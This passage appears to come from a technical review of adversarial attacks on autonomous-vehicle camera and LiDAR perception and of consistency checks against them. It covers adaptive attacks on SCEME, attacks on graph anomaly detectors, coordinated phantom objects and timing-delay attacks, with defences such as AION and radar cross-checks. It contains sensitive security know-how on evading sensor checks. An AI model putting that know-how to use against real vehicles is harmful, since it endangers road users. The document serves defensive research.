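Much the same group then attacked SCEME in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021). They searched for faint changes to an image that would deceive the object detector while keeping SCEME's anomaly scores low. They set SCEME's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. The table gives the share of attacks on PASCAL VOC that achieved both aims, calculated from the two rates they report separately. The ordinary attack is not designed to evade SCEME.

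| Outcome | Ordinary attack, whole image | Adaptive attack, whole image | Adaptive attack, target region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified object | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| Hidden object | 30% | 86% | 79% |
| Added object | 39% | 66% | 33% |

SCEME stopped most ordinary attacks but few adaptive ones. One adaptive attack made the detector report a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, so that the television seemed less out of place. Keeping SCEME's parameters secret helped little. Attackers who trained their own copy on different images did nearly as well, except that they were less successful at hiding objects.

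The check still made attacks harder in some cases. Attacks tended to succeed less often as the number of objects in the image rose. Attackers who could alter only the target region were less successful at adding, hiding and moving objects, with the largest drop for adding. Hiding an object remained easy, probably because a missing object seldom makes the rest of the scene look odd.

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, tested a simpler rule that accepts a list of objects only if every pair of classes has appeared together in the training images. Their context-aware attack changes several labels at once so that the new list passes, and it gets only one attempt, without feedback from the target. They used 500 images containing two to six objects. With the largest image changes they allowed, the attack succeeded 93% of the time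 against a detector the attacker knew, compared with 34% for an attack that ignored context when choosing labels. Against three detectors the attacker had no access to, the context-aware attack succeeded 51% to 62% of the time, compared with 25% to 30% for the other attack.

The rule ignores objects' positions and sizes, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack that did use relative positions and sizes, and improved on other methods by up to 20 percentage points. Its targets had no separate consistency check, so the result doesn't show how well such a check would resist the attack.

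### Does this apply to two sensors?

These success rates come from single-camera experiments, where the attacker could alter the same image that supplied the context, so they don't predict how well attacks would work against a check between camera and LiDAR. An attacker confined to the LiDAR can rewrite every LiDAR node but can't change the camera's graph. This gives the defender a substantial advantage, because the attacker has to fit the false data to a description of the real scene.

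The gap between ordinary and adaptive attacks does apply. On PASCAL VOC, the share of successful misclassifications that SCEME missed rose from 20% to 91% once the attacker took SCEME into account. Hallyburton and Pajic report tests of ordinary attacks only, though they note in their introduction that adaptive attackers have consistently overcome earlier defences.

The claim that the graph check makes attacks harder is still plausible, because an extra condition can never increase how far an attacker can move an object undetected. In the four-object scene, the check lets an attacker move an object up to 3 metres farther away, or up to 5 or 15 metres closer, depending on which relations it compares. But these limits come from geometry and assume that the camera graph has no errors. The three demonstrations don't establish a typical limit for real roads, because the attacker in them didn't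 try to stay within the check's limits.

### Attacks on learned graph checks

The graph neural network that Hallyburton and Pajic suggest for assessing inconsistencies may handle noise better than a fixed rule. But it passes information between nodes, so changing one object can change the network's output for another.

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) demonstrates this effect in networks of water and air-quality sensors. The attacked detectors predict each sensor's next reading from its own past readings and from related sensors, and report an anomaly if the prediction is too far off. The attacker tries to hide a real anomaly at a target sensor or cause a false alarm there. The attacker can't alter the target's readings and may alter those of only five other sensors, each by at most a tenth of its normalised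 range.

The table shows each detector's F1 score before and after the attack.

| Data | Sensors | GDN | TopoGDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 41 | 0.98 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.55 |
| Water treatment | 51 | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.44 |
| Water distribution | 127 | 0.79 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.56 |

The average loss was 50 percentage points for GDN and 36 for TopoGDN, a later version of it. Some of GDN's loss occurs because even random changes disrupt it. Replacing the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values lowered its score on the air-quality data to 0.37, although these changes, unlike the attack's, didn't have to be small. Random changes affected TopoGDN much less, so choosing the sensors and changes carefully mattered more for that model.

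The attacker in this study knows how the sensors are connected and can query the detector, but doesn't know its internal parameters. Malware in a LiDAR might have less information about the check but more control, because it could alter every LiDAR node instead of five. A program that compares edges one by one is less exposed to indirect attacks, because moving the bicycle can change the edge between the bicycle and the van but not the one between the van and the truck.

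### Turning a check against real objects

A check can also give attackers a new way to hide a real object if the vehicle discards whatever fails the check. CARLO, for example, rejects objects that have many laser points behind them. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds such points behind a real object so that CARLO deletes it. With 200 points in a random pattern, the attack removed more than 40% of real objects at 50 metres. It works better at long range because fewer genuine laser points fall on the object, so the false ones outweigh them.

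This is easier than creating a convincing false car, since the points don't have to form a cluster or be at an exact distance. It might therefore work against newer LiDARs, whose random pulse timing scatters false points along the beam, but nobody appears to have tested that.

A graph check could have the same weakness. If the software deletes any object with two conflicting edges, the attacker no longer needs to keep the van's move within limits, because a move large enough to set off the alarm makes the van disappear.

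The attacker might even get the van deleted without altering its data. Suppose they move the bicycle in the LiDAR data from 28 to 23 metres and the truck from 45 to 34. The bicycle is now nearer than the van, and the truck counts as close to the van. The other four edges stay the same. Both conflicts involve the van, so a rule that selects the object common to both would pick the van, even though it is the only one of the three that hasn't moved.

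Comparing distances directly could reveal the mistake if the camera is accurate enough. With a camera error of 5%, the software would find that the bicycle and the truck had moved and the van hadn't. With an error of 10%, both moves would pass a test that accepts 99% of genuine objects, and only the graph check would raise an alarm, wrongly flagging the van.

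## When could an attacker make all the sensors agree on something false?

The graph check compares altered LiDAR data with a camera image that the attacker hasn't touched. An attacker who can reach both sensors might put the same false object, or the same gap, into both. For the sensors to agree, the two false readings must also match in position, size and time. We call an attack that achieves this a coordinated attack.

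### Attacking three sensors without coordination

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when an attacker targets several sensors without coordinating the results. The vehicle has a LiDAR and two cameras, and the check compares distances across the whole image without using object detection.

Two cameras mounted side by side record the same point at slightly different places in their images. The difference d, in pixels, is called the disparity, and it gives the distance

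Z = fb/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. A neural network estimates the disparity for each pixel of the left image. The software then projects the LiDAR points into the same image and converts their distances to disparities. A pixel is inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one. The check raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels exceeds a threshold, which engineers set using data recorded without an attack.

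Zhang and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 sets of KITTI data, with attacks on every combination of the three sensors, seven in all. To attack the LiDAR, they added a false obstacle 6 to 10 metres away to its data. To attack a camera, they added a large bright spot to its image. More than 25% of the compared pixels were inconsistent in most attacked frames, compared with fewer than 20% in most clean frames. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the check detected 99.89% of attacks on average, including every attack on all three sensors.

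These attacks were unrelated, so the sensors had no common false scene to agree on. They were also large. The check caught few of the attacks in which bright spots covered 5% to 15% of the image. A van 25 metres away covers only about 1.5% of an image of this size, so moving it in the LiDAR data would hardly change the total share of inconsistent pixels. To detect this, the software would have to calculate that share separately for each object.

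### Finding the attacked sensor

With three sensors there is only one comparison, and it fails no matter which sensor the attacker has altered. Adding a third camera gives three comparisons. Each uses the leftmost camera as a reference and checks two of the other sensors against each other.

| Attacked sensor | LiDAR and camera 1 | LiDAR and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
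| LiDAR | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Camera 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Camera 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reference camera | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Every row is different, so the software can tell from the pattern which sensor was attacked. In the experiments, this worked 98% of the time. With more cameras, the software can repeat the process. If every comparison fails, it concludes that the reference camera's data is false, removes that camera and picks another. Zhang and colleagues prove that a vehicle with one LiDAR and n cameras can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, as long as at least three sensors are good.

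This result seems too good. A simple argument from secure state estimation, the branch of control theory that deals with corrupted sensors, shows that the truth can be recovered only if fewer than half the sensors give false readings. The result implies that the method could identify three attacked sensors out of six with five cameras and a LiDAR, and eight out of eleven with ten cameras and a LiDAR.

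Suppose an attacker can corrupt any three of six sensors and make them report anything. Three sensors place a van at 25 metres and the other three place it at 50. Either group could be the corrupted one, and the data are the same in both cases, so no software can tell which distance is right. In general, with p sensors of which q may be corrupted, recovering the truth requires

p > 2q.

The condition is also sufficient if each sensor can measure the quantity on its own and noise is negligible, because the true value then has a majority. Sensors that can't measure the quantity don't count towards p. More precisely, any two scenes that the vehicle needs to tell apart must differ in the readings of more than 2q sensors. To detect that something is wrong, it's enough for them to differ in the readings of more than q sensors.

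Zhang and colleagues get past this limit by assuming that any comparison involving an attacked sensor fails. This assumption nearly held for their random attacks, but it rules out coordinated ones. If three of the six sensors, including the reference camera, report the same false scene, their comparisons with one another pass. The method then accepts those three and wrongly identifies the other three as attacked.

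With only a camera and a LiDAR, the vehicle can notice that one sensor's reading is false but can't recover the truth by voting. The fusion defences deleted real objects because of this same problem. The vehicle needs other evidence to decide which sensor to trust, such as an object's history or knowledge of which sensor is harder to attack. If both readings are false and agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

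### One object that misleads both sensors

A physical object reflects both daylight and laser pulses, so it appears in the same place to both sensors without the attacker having to coordinate separate signals. Researchers have designed objects whose shape and colouring make detectors overlook them, so that the camera and LiDAR both indicate an empty road when an object is there.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, simulated pedestrian-like figures in ten nuScenes scenes. They placed the figures 5 to 15 metres ahead of the vehicle, facing four different directions, at five moments in each scene. A camera detector missed the figures in 68% of trials, a camera-LiDAR fusion detector missed them in 96%, and both missed them in 64%. Both detectors missed an ordinary generated pedestrian in only 1% of trials. When the same figures were tested on KITTI data without further changes, both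 detectors missed them in 59% of trials.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated traffic cone that has to stay hidden as the vehicle moves. This is harder because many detectors combine the current LiDAR sweep with earlier ones. BEVFusion, a fusion detector, missed the altered cone in 80.7% of the placements where it had found the ordinary cone. DeepInteraction, another fusion detector, missed it in all of them. Cui and colleagues also adapted MSF-ADV, a 2021 attack by Yulong Cao and colleagues that changes only an object's shape. The adapted attack hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 72.5% of placements but from BEVFusion in only 3%.

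*Agent-OBJ* also includes a comparison with the 2021 attack, but the figures can't be right. They show both detectors missing the object in 20.9% of trials, although the camera detector missed it in only 18.6%.

Cui and colleagues tested whether such objects mislead both sensors by giving the detectors the altered cone's data from one sensor and the ordinary cone's data from the other. The table shows the average confidence that a cone was present. They counted the cone as hidden if this fell below 0.3.

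| Data from the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction failed to detect the cone when only the camera data had changed, even though the LiDAR data still showed an ordinary cone. A fusion detector can therefore miss an object that a separate LiDAR detector might find. A cross-sensor check needs both a LiDAR-only detector and a camera-only one, but neither 2026 study tested the two together, so the evidence that one object can defeat such a check is indirect. Both studies are also simulations, and an object that works in simulation may not work when it is built and placed outdoors.

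Khan and colleagues report in their survey that Yi Zhu and colleagues in 2024 used objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. Adding a third kind of sensor therefore doesn't necessarily stop this type of attack.

If both detectors miss the object, neither scene graph has a node for it. The relations among the other objects are all correct, so the graphs agree and the check passes.

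Cui and colleagues moved the cone's surface by at most 10 centimetres, so the raw LiDAR data still contain returns from a solid object on the road. Software could group the points above the road into clusters and add each cluster to the LiDAR graph as an "unknown object", regardless of what the detector reports. This works best for large or nearby objects. If a LiDAR has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees, the beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, so a cone 70 centimetres high gets about three rows of points at 10 metres and perhaps one at 30.

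The vehicle's motion may also help expose an attack. Cui and colleagues designed another cone to attack BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.07 with the cone 6.5 metres away but 0.60 at 10 metres. A vehicle approaching that cone would probably detect it and then lose it, and a solid object that disappears at close range is suspicious.

### Matching false signals

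An attacker could also send a separate false signal to each sensor and make the two match. Khan simulated the result by adding an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points in the same place in each of 400 KITTI scenes. Half the scenes received a false car and half a false pedestrian, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5%. Its confidence averaged 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians, the latter only just above the 0.5 that Khan required for a success.

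Khan presents this as evidence that agreement between sensors can defeat fusion, but doesn't isolate the effect of that agreement by reporting a test with only the LiDAR data changed. Khan describes the detector as a version of PointPillars, originally designed for LiDAR data alone, that attaches image features to each LiDAR point. LiDAR-only detectors often accept false points, so the image patch may have contributed little. The experiment also doesn't test the phantom against a consistency check.

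It also does not show that anyone could produce the two signals on a road. A LiDAR like the one used for KITTI takes about 100 milliseconds per sweep, and both signals have to arrive within the same short window and keep matching as the vehicle moves. Newer LiDARs randomize their pulse timing, which makes this even harder. Khan leaves a physical test to future work.

If an attacker made the camera and LiDAR agree on a false object, comparing their graphs wouldn't reveal it. In the four-object scene, suppose the attacker adds a pedestrian at 20 metres, between the car and the van. Both graphs gain the same node, with the same edges to the car, van, bicycle and truck. Those edges reveal the false pedestrian only if they describe something impossible, such as the pedestrian occupying the same space as the van.

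Other physical tests have a better chance:

- **Occlusion.** Khan's method adds false points without removing the real ones. Laser returns from the road behind the phantom are still there, although a solid object would have blocked some of them. CARLO, despite its many false alarms, was designed for this case of a phantom on open road.
- **Ground contact.** The phantom has to touch the road at the right distance in both sensors' data. Khan's attacker can meet this condition by choosing the position carefully.
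- **Motion.** If the vehicle approaches from 30 to 20 metres, the phantom has to become 1.5 times as tall in the image. Khan tested single frames, so the results don't show whether a phantom could keep this up.

The surface that carries a projected image limits the attacker as well. Khan suggests the road as one option. If the camera is 1.65 metres above the ground, the roof of a car 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away appears 7.5 pixels below the horizon. The road at that height in the image is 220 metres away, so the attacker would have to project the phantom car's roof there. A pedestrian taller than 1.65 metres would extend above the horizon, where there is no road to project onto. With a second camera, the vehicle could measure the distances to different parts of the projection and detect that they don't belong to one upright object.

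Common-sense rules are less useful, because a vehicle that ignored a pedestrian in the middle of a motorway as implausible would be dangerous.

### Components that the sensors share

The bound on corrupted sensors treats each sensor as a separate target. In a real vehicle, the sensors often send their data through the same network to the same computer, so a single break-in may be enough to alter all of it. Security then depends on the number of separate paths an attacker has to compromise, which may be one even in a vehicle with a dozen sensors.

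*On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks of this kind. A later version, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describes three ways an attacker could get into the vehicle's systems: connecting to the vehicle physically, for instance during maintenance; exploiting a flaw in a remote connection or software update system; or planting malicious code or hardware during manufacturing.

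The possible damage depends on the component:

| Shared component | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|
| Supplier or software update | The software in several sensors or detectors |
| Vehicle network | The content, timing or order of messages |
| Common clock | The time at which data seem to originate |
| Fusion computer | Any sensor's data, the detections and the alarm itself |

An attacker who has compromised the fusion computer can switch off the graph check, so they don't need to get false data past it. Running the check on a separate computer would help only if that computer received the data directly from the sensors.

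An attacker who can rewrite both data streams still has to invent a scene that looks right in both. Replaying old recordings avoids this difficulty, because they show a real scene and only the time is wrong. Every object in them stands on the road, moves naturally and has the right relations to the others.

### Genuine data at the wrong time

Fusion software uses timestamps to decide which camera image belongs with which LiDAR sweep. *STA* (2026), a paper on attacks against learned driving policies, gives the usual rule. The software accepts a pair if

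|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where t_C and t_L are the reported times. The true times u_C and u_L can be much farther apart if an attacker delays messages or changes their timestamps. The images and points are genuine, so a test for altered content finds nothing.

Shahriar and colleagues measured how such delays affect two fusion detectors, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table gives the average precision for cars, out of 100.

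| Delay of one frame | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 89 |
| Camera | About 84 | 82 |
| LiDAR | 10 | 31 |
| Both | About 10 | 10 |

The collapse is less severe than it looks, at least on KITTI. Each frame lasts about a tenth of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre in that time. Under KITTI's usual IoU threshold for cars, an error of that size counts as a complete miss, although the vehicle would still perceive a car there.

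Longer delays are more dangerous. If a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, data half a second old make a stopped car appear 10 metres farther away than it is. The later version of the study includes a test with automotive network hardware and another with Autoware in a simulator. The delays caused simulated collisions and braking for obstacles that were no longer there.

A three-frame delay in the camera data alone lowered a tracker's accuracy score by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered it by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames in both lowered it by 60.5%. Equal delays keep events in order, so the tracker still links detections correctly, but its information about the road is out of date.

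### Detecting a delay with AION

Shahriar and colleagues also propose a defence called AION, which compares the content of the two streams and ignores their timestamps. A neural network turns each camera image and LiDAR sweep into a vector, and learns to make the vectors similar if the two come from the same moment. AION then fills a matrix S, where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between camera frame i and LiDAR frame j. In normal driving, the highest values lie on the diagonal, but a delay shifts them away from it.

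An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the matrix with the highest total similarity φ. For a window of w frames that match perfectly, the diagonal adds up to w, so the anomaly score is

a = w − φ.

In the 2025 tests, AION's ROC-AUC was 0.92 to 0.98. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, tests a newer version on seven kinds of timing attack. The next table shows some of its results. "Frozen" means the sensor's stream keeps repeating an old frame.

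| Attack | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frozen | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LiDAR frozen | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Both delayed at random | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Both in reverse order | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Both frozen together | 0.13 | 0.10 |

AION detects attacks well unless the camera and LiDAR streams are wrong in the same way. It does no better than chance when both streams run in reverse. When both freeze together, it does far worse than chance because it scores the attacked data as more normal than clean data.

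The formula suggests that this happens because identical frames throughout the window make every entry in the matrix high, not just those on the diagonal. A path that leaves the diagonal can then collect more than w entries. In a window of three frames, it could pass through five cells and total near 5, giving an anomaly score of about −2.

A defender could also treat unusually low scores as suspicious, which would turn the 0.10 into 0.90 for this attack. But the paper points out that a vehicle waiting at a red light on a quiet street produces the same pattern. It suggests comparing the images with inertial sensors or with data from the vehicle's internal network, because images that don't change while the wheels are turning indicate a problem.

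A steady delay is harder to detect than a freeze. At constant speed, images from half a second ago show the same motion that the wheel sensors measure now. The two differ when the vehicle turns or brakes. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its speed falls by 3 metres per second before the delayed images begin to show the braking.

A graph check adds little here. If only the LiDAR data are late, all the parked cars shift by nearly the same amount relative to the ego vehicle, so the relations among them stay the same. Only relations that involve moving objects can change. With a half-second delay, an oncoming car travelling at 15 metres per second appears 7.5 metres out of place, which may or may not be enough to change its order relative to a parked van. If the camera and LiDAR data are equally late, the two graphs agree completely.

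Protecting the timestamps is a more direct defence. The protocol that synchronises clocks in many vehicle networks has no built-in authentication, as the October 2025 version of the timing study points out. The default setup of ROS 2, the messaging software that Autoware uses, also lacks authentication. Adding signatures would stop an intruder on the network from giving old data a new timestamp, but it would not stop a compromised sensor from doing so.

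### Adding an independent view

The simplest addition is a second camera, which lets the vehicle measure distance instead of guessing it from an object's size. Zhang and colleagues cite an error below 2% for the two-camera network they use, compared with about 9% for one of the best single-camera methods at the time.

If two cameras are half a metre apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van 25 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If an attacker alters the LiDAR data to place the van at 50 metres, the LiDAR points imply a disparity of 10 pixels. Applied to the van alone, the 3-pixel rule would limit the move to about 4 metres back or 3 metres closer, even on an empty road where a graph check has nothing to compare. The limit loosens with distance, so a van at 40 metres could be moved back almost 13 metres. A second camera doesn't help against an attacker who controls the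 computer that processes both images, and an object that fools one camera may well fool another that uses the same detector.

A viewpoint farther away reveals much more, because a false shift in the van's position along the ego vehicle's line of sight is a sideways shift when viewed from the side. From a roadside camera 25 metres to the side of the van, the false position at 50 metres would be 45 degrees away from the true one.

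*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) tests a method that compares LiDAR data from neighbouring vehicles. Mobile networks can't carry every vehicle's full point cloud, so each vehicle sends only the regions that probably contain objects. Two vehicles may scan opposite sides of the same car, so the method fills in the missing side with a mirror image before comparing the surfaces. Zhang describes the experiments as preliminary and the accuracy as fair. The vehicles would also need to know their own positions and the time precisely, and a neighbour's report might be false.

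Radar would give the vehicle a third distance measurement from its own sensors. Khan and colleagues explain that radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, speed and direction, and that it works in rain and fog but shows less detail than a camera or LiDAR. If the LiDAR places a van at 50 metres while the radar and a rough camera estimate place it near 25, the vehicle can reject the LiDAR's measurement. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, a radar echo that matches the camera's detection would be a reason to treat the pedestrian as real.

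Radar also measures speed directly, which helps against slow drift. If a false track moves away at 5 metres per second while the radar measures a constant gap, the conflict is visible almost immediately. This argument is based on what radar measures, not on an experiment, and it assumes that the attacker controls only one of the three sensors. Malware in the computer that receives data from all three could also change the radar data.
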